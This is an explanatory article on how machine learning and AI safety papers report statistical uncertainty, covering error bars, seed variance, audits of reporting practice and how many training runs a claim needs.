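# Statistical reporting in AI safety papers and in mainstream machine learning papers

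## What must a result say about its own uncertainty?

Statistical reporting means stating, alongside a measured result, how much that result would change if somebody repeated the work. In machine learning, repeating the work can mean training the system again, testing it on new questions, or asking it the same questions again. AI safety research studies harmful, unsafe or misaligned behaviour in AI systems and ways to find or reduce it. Its results are much like those in the rest of the field. In both, a researcher runs a model on some test items, counts the outcomes, and publishes a percentage. How much a reader can conclude from that percentage depends on a few statistical ideas, nearly all of which one small example can illustrate.

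If a language model gives harmful answers to 75 out of 150 harmful prompts, a safety paper would normally report an attack success rate of 50%. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge (a rule, a classifier or another language model that labels answers) counts the answer as harmful. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), which argues that safety evaluations of language models lack robustness, works through this case. It treats each prompt as a toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and finds that any bias from 41.7% to 58.3% fits 75 successes in 150 tosses. The result therefore supports only the claim that the rate is somewhere in that range, and a rival model that scored 45% on a set of the same size may be no safer. A set of 150 is not unusually small, since Beyer and colleagues put the usual size of a safety dataset at 100 to 500 harmful prompts.

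### Where the range comes from

The standard deviation measures how far single measurements typically lie from their average. If half of 150 answers are harmful, and each harmful answer counts as 1 and each harmless one as 0, the average is 0.5. Every value lies exactly 0.5 from that average, so the standard deviation is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 with 15,000 prompts if half the answers were harmful.

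The standard error is the estimated spread of the average itself over repetitions of the whole experiment, and it does shrink as the experiment grows. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 150$, the standard error is 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points. Since $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error to 2.0 points takes four times as many prompts, or 600. If a paper doesn't define its "±", the number after it could be either the standard deviation or the standard error, which differ by a factor of about twelve in this example.

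A 95% confidence interval is roughly the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the formula that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for tests of language models. For the result from Beyer and colleagues, this gives 42.0% to 58.0%, slightly narrower than the limits they got from an exact binomial method. The formula fails for rates near 0% or 100%, which are often the ones that matter in safety work. If a model gives 0 harmful answers out of 150, the formula's standard error is zero, but the exact method still allows a true rate of up to about 2.4%.

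The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true value, across all its valid applications. Any single interval, such as 42% to 58%, either contains the true value or doesn't, so the 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies in that range. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains this and other common misreadings.

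Miller's formulas give valid intervals only if the test questions can be treated as a random draw from a much larger imaginary population, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain summary of his paper, calls a "question universe". Harmful prompts are rarely drawn at random; people usually write them or pick them from older collections. The range of 42% to 58% therefore applies to the rate over an imagined supply of prompts much like these 150, not to requests in a quite different style.

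Suppose the developer adds a defence, and the defended model gives 60 harmful answers on another 150 prompts, a rate of 40% compared with 50% for the undefended model. If the two models had the same true rate, a gap of ten points or more in either direction would turn up in about 8% of such experiments. That 8% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no true difference and every other assumption behind the calculation held. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant.

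The calculation behind p = 0.08 starts by assuming that chance produced the gap, so it cannot give the probability that chance did. For this reason, Greenland and colleagues reject reading a p-value of 0.08 as an 8% probability that chance produced the result. Concluding that the defence does nothing would also be a mistake, because the best estimate is still a ten-point improvement. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the experiment hardly settles the matter either way. A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found these errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

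The defence experiment has low statistical power. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. If the defence cuts the rate from 50% to 40%, a comparison with 150 prompts per model will reach significance only about 41% of the time. Reaching the customary target of 80% takes nearly 400 prompts per model, or fewer if both models are tested on the same prompts, because the shared difficulty of the prompts then cancels out. Smaller gaps require much larger samples. In Miller's illustration, detecting a gap of 3 points with 80% power takes 969 independent questions, even when both models answer the same ones.

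Running many tests, or picking the best of many results, raises the chance that some apparent finding is luck. This is called the multiple comparisons problem. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, gives the standard example. Twenty independent tests at the 0.05 level on data with no real effect will produce one "significant" result on average, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Researchers can correct for this, but doing so reduces statistical power.

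### Three things that can vary

A measured score can vary with at least three things: the training run that produced the model, the choice of test prompts, and the answers the model happened to give. The calculations so far counted only the variation from the prompts, with one answer to each.

Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the network's weights and the order in which it meets the examples. A random seed is the number that fixes those choices, so repeating an experiment with a new seed usually gives a somewhat different model. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on scores in five tasks from image recognition, language and biology. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data changed the scores most. The starting weights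 generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples. The total variation was as large as the typical improvement that published papers claimed over their predecessors.

The other two sources are easier to see together. A language model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on Monday and a harmful answer on Tuesday. Miller splits the variance of an average score accordingly. If a researcher collects $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts, then

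$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is a prompt's own long-run rate of harmful answers, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ expresses how much prompts differ from one another, and $\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance among answers to one and the same prompt. Extra answers shrink only the second term.

If the success rates of the 150 prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as Miller assumes for illustration, differences between prompts contribute 1/12 to the variance and random variation between answers to the same prompt contributes 1/6. These add up to 1/4, the $p(1-p)$ of the opening case. With one answer per prompt, the standard error is again 4.1 points. Ten answers per prompt reduce it to 2.6, but no number of answers can reduce it below 2.4, because there are still only 150 prompts.

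Many robustness tests remove randomness by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. Beyer and colleagues describe this as the dominant setup. Rerunning the test then returns the same score every time, but that does not make the score precise. In Miller's example, prompts that used to succeed 70% of the time now always succeed, those that succeeded 30% of the time now never do, and the variance between prompts triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error is back at 4.1 points, and repeated sampling can no longer reduce it.

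### An error bar covers only what somebody repeated

Some papers run an evaluation several times on the same questions and report the spread of the scores. Wang (2025) objects in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this leaves out the noise from the choice of questions, but allows an exception for tests that are only meant to measure performance on those particular questions, like a driving exam with a published list. Wang's measurements also suggest that the omission often matters less than one might fear. When two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually adds more noise to the difference between their scores than the choice of questions does, but a reader can only know this if someone has measured both.

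A paper can also report an error bar for the sampling of test questions but none for the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks comparing recipes for teaching language models to reason in Greek before they retrained one configuration with only the seed changed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The largest gap, 7.7 points, exceeded every difference between recipes that they had been interpreting, while the sampling error of their 1,000-question benchmark was ±3.4 points. Because 7.7 is a full range and 3.4 is the half-width of an interval, the fairer comparison is between the standard deviation across runs, 4.4 points, and the standard error from the questions, about 1.7. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation, especially as two nearly coincide and the third collapsed, but a larger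 benchmark would not have prevented the collapse.

A score can vary more when the same model is retested than when the model is retrained. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models on maths problems without supplying the correct answers, reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three training runs, and of 0.2 to 1.2 points when the same trained model answers the same questions again. Neither figure includes the variation that comes from which problems are in the test set. One of the paper's test sets has only 30 problems, and on Miller's assumption of evenly spread difficulty, this variation would have a standard deviation of about 5 points for a single score, though much of it cancels when methods are compared on the same problems.

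A reader needs to know a paper's unit of analysis, which is what it counts as one independent observation. This could be a prompt, a response, a training run, or a whole campaign of testing. Krishnamachari gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million network packets in a single run and claims a sample size of a million. The packets share one simulated network and one seed, so the researcher has one observation. The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Ten answers to each of 150 prompts make 1,500 answers, but putting $n = 1{,}500$ into the binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points, half the correct 2.6.

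### Comparing like with like

The source of uncertainty that matters most depends on the claim. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates this with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells needs to know how accurate that one finished classifier is, which it can measure with a large enough set of test cells. A company that sells an email program that learns to filter each customer's junk mail needs to know which learning algorithm to build in. A large test set isn't enough for this, because the algorithm produces a different filter each time it runs, so the company has to run it repeatedly and measure how much the results vary.

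Papers on language models divide the same way. Some compare ways of training, and for them training runs are the scarce quantity, since each run costs a great deal of computing. Others test a fixed model, and there the prompts are scarce. Good harmful prompts take effort to write, and attacking them can be expensive too. GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request, needs 256,000 passes through the model for every prompt at its default settings, by Beyer and colleagues' count. Both kinds of paper occur in both literatures:

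| | Safety example | Mainstream example | Scarce quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares ways of training | A training method meant to make models refuse harmful requests | A recipe for teaching a model to reason in Greek | Training runs |
| Tests a fixed model | Attack success rate on 150 harmful prompts | Accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems | Prompts |

The bottom row is a close match. Wang calculates that the standard error for a model that solves half of HumanEval is 4 points, the same as for the harmful prompts. The 150-prompt safety test and the Greek training study did different jobs, so the fact that only the training study varied its seeds doesn't show a difference between the two research cultures. A safety paper that trains a defence and then tests it on 150 prompts does both jobs, so it needs several training runs as well as enough prompts. An interval computed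 from the prompts of a single run leaves out the variation between runs.

From here on, "safety paper" means a paper whose main claim concerns harmful, unsafe or misaligned behaviour of an AI system, or a way to find or reduce it. "Mainstream paper" means a paper from a general machine learning venue whose main claim concerns performance or method, not safety. Some papers are hard to classify. Beyer and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest general venues, but their main claim makes theirs a safety paper. Miller works at Anthropic, a developer that also publishes safety research, but his paper covers evaluations of any kind and is mainstream if it fits either category. A study of models that invent facts could fit either, depending on whether the inventions are treated as errors or as harms. Any count of how many safety papers report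 error bars therefore depends partly on who classified the papers, and a difference of a few percentage points between the two literatures could come from that alone.

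## How often do mainstream machine learning papers report uncertainty?

A literature audit counts how many papers in a defined sample follow a given practice. Most audits of mainstream machine learning cover papers from 2017 to 2020. For the large general conferences, their results range from 3% to 56% of papers, largely because each team counted something different.

### Two counts from 2017

The closest reading of papers from a general venue is *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018), by three researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London. From all 679 papers that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, published in 2017, they selected the 121 that proposed a new supervised learning method for data in tables. In supervised learning, a system learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Two of the researchers read each paper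 independently against a question sheet, and the third stepped in when they disagreed.

Of these, 32% gave a confidence interval for the new method's performance. None of them explained how they computed the interval or cited a source for the formula. Only 3%, about four papers, formally compared the new method with a rival, for example by using a significance test.

The 3% figure for formal comparisons is the more worrying one, because a paper that proposes a method usually claims that it beats another, and an interval around one score doesn't test that claim. Only 55% of the papers included a state-of-the-art rival. Even if all four formal comparisons came from those papers, only 6% of them would have made one.

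Király and colleagues deliberately used a lenient test, checking whether a paper gave an interval but not whether the interval was correct. Since no paper explained its intervals, the reviewers must have taken the notation on trust, and some of the 32% may have reported standard deviations rather than confidence intervals. They chose supervised learning because they expected the field's standards to be highest there. If they were right, reporting was no better in the rest of the conference, which they did not review.

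A much cruder count of papers from the same year gives a far lower figure. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, searched the text of the 194 papers at ICLR 2017, another large general conference. Of these, 174 had the word "experiment" in a heading, but only 11 (about 6% of the 194) contained the phrase "confidence interval". A search for nine terms connected with hypothesis testing, such as "p-value" and "t-test", also found 11 papers.

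A search like this misses any paper that reports "±" or "standard deviation" without using the listed words. It also counts papers that mention a term without applying it, and a search for "t-test" also matches "post-test". Bajgar and colleagues call their survey rough and limited. The gap between 32% and 6% probably comes more from how the papers were counted than from differences between the conferences.

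They also looked at papers on two popular reading comprehension benchmarks. More than ten papers had reported results on the Children's Book Test. None used a significance test or a confidence interval, and most reported only the score of the best single model, without the number of models trained. Four papers at ICLR 2017 reported results on the other benchmark, SQuAD, and none included a significance test, a confidence interval or an average over several runs.

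Reporting only the best model is a problem because the best of a larger batch tends to score higher. If the scores of repeated training runs follow a bell curve, the best of five runs lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten lies 1.54 above it. A team that can afford ten runs therefore has a head start of nearly 0.4 standard deviations over a team with five, even if both are training the same system. Researchers usually pick the winner on one set of questions, the validation set, and report its score on another, the test set. Bajgar and colleagues show that the expected test score is then

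$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\,b_n$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, $\rho$ is the correlation between validation and test scores, and $b_n$ is 1.16 for five runs and 1.54 for ten. In some of their own experiments $\rho$ was almost zero. Picking the best model then gains nothing, and the published score is simply one random draw from a range that the reader never sees.

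### The decline of testing in machine translation

Unlike these two counts, a count of machine translation papers can show a trend. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) annotated 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020 at the main natural language processing conferences. Each paper had "MT" or "translation" in its title and compared at least two systems. The annotations record whether each paper tested any difference in automatic scores for statistical significance.

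Statistical significance testing in machine translation papers peaked in 2011, when 65% of papers (26 of 40) used it. Its use fell sharply after 2016, and by 2020 the large majority of papers did no testing. Authors relied instead on the size of the difference in BLEU, a score that measures how far a system's output overlaps with a human translation. In 2019 and 2020, 82.1% of papers used only BLEU to evaluate their systems, compared with 74.3% over the whole period.

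Marie and colleagues showed why the size of a score gap can't replace a significance test. They took the output of a Japanese-to-English system that scored 25.5 on BLEU and replaced one translated sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times, which lowered the score to 18.7. By their account, most papers would treat a gap of just 1.1 points as evidence of a better system, yet a paired bootstrap test correctly found no significant difference between the two outputs. The test repeatedly draws a new set of sentences from the test set, with repeats allowed, and compares the outputs on each draw. Because the whole gap came from one sentence, the outputs tie on the roughly 37% of draws that leave it out.

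The paired bootstrap needs the rival system's translations, but authors increasingly had only its score. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their systems with scores copied from earlier papers, a practice that was rare before 2015. This may partly explain why testing declined, though Marie and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

They counted a paper as a "yes" if it contained even one statistical test, and they did not judge whether the test was a good one. The bootstrap also captures only the variation from the choice of test sentences, not the variation between training runs.

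### Errors in the tests that papers do run

In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked for errors in 49 papers, published between 2000 and 2018, on predicting which parts of a program contain defects. They report demonstrable errors in 22 of the papers. Sixteen had arithmetical errors, such as performance figures that could not all have come from the same table of right and wrong predictions. Only seven had statistical errors, and one of these also had an arithmetical error.

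All seven statistical errors were failures to fully correct for running multiple tests. Thirteen papers used significance tests, with a median of 100 tests per paper and a maximum of 2,000, and twelve of them ran more than one test. Of those twelve, five corrected for the number of tests, six did not, and one corrected some of its tests but not another 84. If none of the differences were real, a paper with 100 uncorrected tests at the usual 0.05 level would still report about five significant findings. Seven out of twelve is a serious error rate, but it comes from very few papers.

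Shepperd and colleagues had gathered the 49 papers for another purpose and call them a convenience sample that may not represent other areas of machine learning. They could not check the arithmetic in 14 papers that gave too little information. At one point they leave out those 14 and put the error rate at "22 out of 35", but three of the 22 papers with errors are among the 14. According to their table, 19 of the 35 papers have errors.

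### What authors say they do

For *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked authors a few questions about the experiments in their published papers. According to Varoquaux's summary, 35.6% of the NeurIPS authors and 48.6% of the ICLR authors replied. Studies typically reported four results per model on each task to measure variation, and about half used a different random seed for each experiment.

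This sounds much better than what the readers of 2017 papers had found, but the two are hard to compare. More than half of the authors didn't answer, and careful experimenters may be more willing to describe their experiments. An author who repeats a run four times may still print only the average. For papers that did not change the seed each time, it is also unclear what varied between the four results. They could come from four different splits of the data, which measure a different source of noise.

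Conference checklists cover far more authors. *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (Pineau and Sinha, 2019) presents the answers from NeurIPS 2019. Asked whether they included clearly defined error bars, 49% of authors answered yes, 15% no, and 36% "not applicable". 56% said they reported an average with a measure of variation.

The 36% share of "not applicable" answers is surprisingly high, given that only about 9% of papers gave theory as their main subject. Since 89% of authors said that they had described how they ran their experiments, at least a quarter of all authors must have described experiments and also declared that error bars did not apply to them. Excluding the "not applicable" answers raises the yes share from 49% to 77%, so the same data could be used to praise or criticise the field.

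Authors also tend to overstate what their papers contain. At the same conference, 38.8% of authors said that their submission linked to its code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) cites these numbers as a warning about its own data. If authors exaggerated about error bars to the same degree, the 49% would shrink to about 35%, close to the 32% that Király and colleagues found by reading papers. No one has shown that the degree is the same, but the rise from 32% in 2017 to 49% in 2019 could come entirely from relying on authors' own reports instead of reading the papers, with no improvement in the papers themselves.

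Magnusson and colleagues analysed the checklists of 10,405 submissions to four natural language processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors answered yes to the item on summary statistics for fewer than half of the submissions, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. EMNLP 2020 asked for expected validation performance, or another measure of mean and variance, as a function of how many settings the authors had tried. EMNLP 2021 asked for summary statistics such as the mean, variance or error bars. The share of yes answers differed by 27.3 points between the two, whereas the share for items with stable wording generally changed by at most 6.6 points between conferences. Even a yes to the simpler version doesn't show that a paper reported error bars, because an author who reports only a mean can honestly answer yes.

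Some authors don't seem to have read the questions. In 664 submissions, about 6% of the total, every answer was yes. Those papers had a lower acceptance rate than average at all four conferences, which Magnusson and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers judged the papers rather than the checklist answers.

In their presentation, Pineau and Sinha also report that they read 50 papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from the 2018 general conferences and found that about 5% used significance tests. That figure must be rounded, since 5% of 50 is 2.5, but it is close to the 3% that Király and colleagues found for formal comparisons.

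### Has reporting improved since 2020?

Reporting has clearly become more common in graph machine learning, which deals with data in the form of nodes and links, such as molecules or social networks. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) uses an automated pipeline to extract results from papers in this subfield. The share of papers that report standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since. The 2017 figure is close to the 32% for NeurIPS papers in the same year, which is some evidence that roughly a third is about right for 2017.

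The 80% figure counts any paper in which more than 30% of the results carry a standard deviation, so some of those papers give none for most of their results. Graph models are also mostly small, and retraining one ten times takes little compute. The figure may reflect what researchers do when repeating a run is that easy, which it isn't for large language models. Varoquaux attributed the small number of repeated results in 2019 and 2020 mainly to computing cost, and the cost of training leading models has risen greatly since.

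The most recent checklist data come from EMNLP 2025, which published its authors' answers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers and found that authors answered yes most often to the group of questions about computational experiments. One question in that group mentions error bars, but it asks both whether the paper reports descriptive statistics and whether it is clear if the numbers are a maximum, a mean or a single run. An author who ran everything once and said so meets the second condition and could plausibly answer yes.

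Jinnath and Zhao also examined the explanations authors gave for their answers. Authors who answer yes must cite the section where the information appears, and the cited section sometimes did not address the question. In main-conference papers, 44.9% of the explanations for answering no were empty or no longer than ten words. The explanations for questions about experiments were better than the rest.

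The 2019 checklist answers appear to be the most recent count of error bars for NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR as a whole, though a newer one may exist. A 2025 review by Bean and colleagues covers 445 language model benchmarks, but only includes papers that present a benchmark. Labour is no longer much of an obstacle to a new count. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences, including these three, on a set of reproducibility variables. The researchers first tried the method on 400 papers and ran the model five times to check that its labels were consistent.

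More mainstream papers probably report some measure of spread now than in 2017, because NeurIPS began asking about it in 2019 and reporting improved a great deal in graph machine learning, the one subfield with a continuous record. The size of the overall increase is unknown, and the improvement in graph machine learning stopped four years ago. In machine translation, reporting got worse.

| Papers | Who counted | Practice | Share |
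|---|---|---|---|
| 121 supervised learning papers, NeurIPS 2017 | Readers (Király and colleagues) | Confidence interval | 32% |
| The same 121 papers | Readers (Király and colleagues) | Formal comparison | 3% |
| 194 papers, ICLR 2017 | Text search (Bajgar and colleagues) | The phrase "confidence interval" | 6% |
| 40 machine translation papers, 2011 | Readers (Marie and colleagues) | Significance test | 65%, the peak year |
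| Submissions to NeurIPS 2019 | Authors (Pineau and Sinha) | Clearly defined error bars | 49% |
| 10,405 submissions, 2020–2021 | Authors (Magnusson and colleagues) | Summary statistics | Under 50% |
| Graph machine learning papers since 2022 | Automated pipeline (*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*) | Standard deviations on over 30% of results | About 80% |

### What a count of error bars misses

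A tally of "yes" answers to the current NeurIPS checklist can include papers that give exact counts instead of error bars. Authors state whether their paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance, and add a sentence to justify their answer. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a paper on reporting standards for research on AI agents, answers yes but explains that it gives exact counts "rather than error bars" because its experiment re-grades results that others had already released, so running it again would give identical numbers. This reasoning is sound for claims about only those released results, but for claims about agent evaluations in general, the choice of which results to re-grade is also a source of uncertainty.

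*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) answers no, on the grounds that an experiment with 9 models and 16 datasets very probably makes statistical errors negligible. This argument has some merit, because an average over many datasets is steadier than a score on one. But the 144 combinations aren't independent observations, since all nine models answer the same 16 sets of questions, and the size of the whole experiment doesn't reduce the uncertainty in a claim about one model on one dataset. A tally of the answers would record a frank no for this paper and a yes for the one without error bars.

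A "yes" for reporting uncertainty can cover different quantities, even within one paper. *Local-Order Auxiliary Losses Can Improve Autoencoder Reconstruction* (2025) gives the standard deviation over repeated training in a table and one standard deviation over slices of the validation data in a figure. The paper labels both, but many papers don't specify which quantity they report. If five training runs have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, a paper could correctly print "± 2.0" for the standard deviation, "± 0.9" for the standard error, or "± 2.5" for a 95% confidence interval that accounts for the small number of runs. A reader who mistakes the 0.9 for a confidence interval will think the result is nearly three times as precise as it is, and an audit that only looks for "±" will rate all three ways of reporting as equally good.

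An error bar that measures the wrong source of noise is a bigger problem than an unlabelled one. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had published only the ±3.4 points of sampling error in their Greek study, the figure would have been correct and clearly defined, and the paper would have counted as reporting uncertainty in most of the audits above. But readers could have learned almost nothing from that figure about whether one recipe was better than another, because most of the noise came from the seed.

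Counting papers with error bars can also make reporting look worse than it is. A purely theoretical paper has no results to put error bars on, and if one system answers 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly and another answers 5,000, nobody needs a significance test to rule out luck in the choice of questions. The ideal share of papers with error bars is therefore below 100%, but nobody has worked out what it is.

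A better audit would check each error bar against the claim it supports. Király and colleagues came closest, with a question on their sheet about whether a paper distinguishes the fitted model's performance from the algorithm's performance when retrained. Dietterich separated these two claims in 1998, using a blood-cell classifier and a junk-mail filter as examples, and they need different error bars. A text search can find a "±" in seconds, but answering Király and colleagues' question takes a reader who understands the experiment.

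## How many training runs does a claim need, and how many are reported?

When a paper claims that one training method beats another, each training run counts as one observation. Researchers usually have few runs. In Bouthillier and Varoquaux's survey, authors typically reported only four results per model.

Two runs of the same training setup can give very different results because small random differences early in training can grow. This is especially likely in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and produces its own training data. An agent that happens to find a good move early will see more of the situations that follow from it, while one that doesn't may never reach them. Even runs with the same random seed can differ, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and this changes the rounding.

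### The same algorithm twice

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave p = 0.0016 when averaged over the whole of training.

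A single split of ten runs shows that this can happen, but not how often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured the frequency in *How Many Random Seeds?*. They began with a similar example, comparing two copies of the same program, labeled "Algo1" and "Algo2", on HalfCheetah with five seeds each. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval put Algo1 ahead by 259 to 1,564 points.

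Colas and colleagues then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and tested each pair for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test found a false difference slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time, and the bootstrap test did so about 10% of the time. The bootstrap resamples the runs already collected, and five runs rarely include the extremes, so its intervals are too narrow. They advise against it with fewer than 20 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default because it assumes less about the shape of the data, but warns that it needs more runs than a t-based interval.

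Few papers used 20 runs. Henderson and colleagues list the number of runs in seven well-known papers from 2015 to 2017. Three used five runs, one used three, and one used between three and nine. The other two reported only their best runs, such as the top two or the top five, which is the practice Bajgar and colleagues criticised.

### What five runs can detect

Using few runs also makes it easy to miss a real improvement. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm that differ in how they add random exploration. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, and the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave p = 0.1, so the gap of 1,382 was not significant. They calculated that a test with five runs of each variant would miss a true gap of that size 51% of the time, and a test with ten would miss it 19% of the time. When they ran ten of each, the difference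 was significant (p = 0.0037).

Those miss rates are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. For the more common two-sided test, the same calculation gives a miss rate of roughly two thirds with five runs and 30% with ten.

The general formula for the number of runs $n$ that each recipe needs is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

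where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, and the two $z$ values are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. With those values the formula reduces to about $15.7 \times (\sigma/\Delta)^2$.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), on training language models by reinforcement learning, calculates how many runs a claim needs from a measured spread of about 5 percentage points between seeds. The number of runs quadruples when the improvement to be detected halves. A 5-point improvement needs 16 runs per recipe, a 3-point improvement needs 44, and a 2-point improvement, the size of many published results, needs about 99.

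Turning the calculation around gives the smallest difference that a two-sided t-test will detect 80% of the time at the same 5-point spread:

| Training runs per recipe | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15 points |
| 5 | 10 points |
| 10 | 6.6 points |
| 17 | 5 points |
| 100 | 2 points |

The table has 17 runs where the formula gives 16 because researchers have to estimate the spread from the same runs, which loses a little precision at 17 runs and a lot at three. At the spread Kirouane and Petrocheilos found in their Greek study, three runs of each recipe would have detected only gaps of about 14 points or more, far larger than any gap between recipes they had been interpreting.

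The formula depends on an accurate estimate of $\sigma$, and a small pilot study tends to underestimate it. Colas and colleagues show that a standard deviation estimated from five runs is about 6% too low on average, and an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. In their example, a 40% underestimate would lead a researcher to plan 7 runs per algorithm instead of the 17 needed. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, which is more than most papers use for the whole experiment.

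### A hundred runs of Atari

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that three to ten runs were still the norm. One reason is the computing time required. Five runs on each of the 50 or more games in the standard Atari benchmark take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Their case study uses Atari 100k, a benchmark that needs less computing because an agent gets only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Of the 18 papers they cite that report results on it, 15 used three or five runs.

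"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" retrained five published algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark. Because scores differ so much from game to game, the paper rescaled them so that 0 is a player making random moves and 1 is an average human. It then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and recalculated the usual summary, the median across games, for each set. The medians varied enough to change conclusions. For example, an algorithm called DER may be better than one called OTR, although the published scores ranked them the other way round. The paper estimates that the median requires 50 to 100 runs.

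The median is a wasteful summary. It comes from sorting the average scores of the 26 games and taking the middle, so it depends directly on at most two games, and an agent could score zero on nearly half of them without changing it. The mean has the opposite weakness, because one game with an enormous score can dominate it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it takes three steps:

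1. Put all 260 scores in one list and sort them.
2. Discard the lowest 65 and the highest 65.
3. Average the remaining 130.

To get a 95% interval, they use a stratified bootstrap. For each game, the researcher draws ten scores at random from that game's ten, with repeats allowed, and then calculates the interquartile mean of the new set of 260. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Pooling 26 games gives the bootstrap 260 scores to resample, compared with five in the HalfCheetah comparison. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm and found that it worked well with as few as ten runs per game, but that the intervals were too narrow with three.

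This makes a handful of runs more informative, but it doesn't make up for having too few. The interval also treats the 26 games as fixed, so it doesn't measure uncertainty about performance on other games. The interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of the scores by design, which would be a strange choice for a safety test, where the worst runs may matter most.

They computed similar intervals for other benchmarks and found that many claimed improvements were uncertain. On a set of robot control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to have beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, a number of the methods claimed as improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance that one of their runs would beat one run of the old method on a randomly chosen game. A 60% chance can still reflect a small but real advantage.

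More runs can't fix a comparison that scores two methods differently. One of the five Atari papers reported each agent's best score during training instead of its final score. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far higher than that paper's own algorithm.

### Varying more than the seed

Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparisons between supervised learning methods. They declared a winner if the gap between two methods exceeded about two standard deviations, a threshold they matched to the typical size of published improvements. With one run per method, this rule produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs reduced false winners to under 5% but raised the misses to about 90%. Misses rose because many meaningful improvements are only about one standard deviation, and averaging removed most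 of the noise that had sometimes pushed the measured gap above the threshold.

They propose instead measuring how often the new method beats the old one when both run on the same random splits of the data. They call the new method better if this rate is clearly above 50% and could plausibly be 75% or more. In the simulations, this test wrongly declared a winner about 5% of the time and missed a real improvement about 30% of the time.

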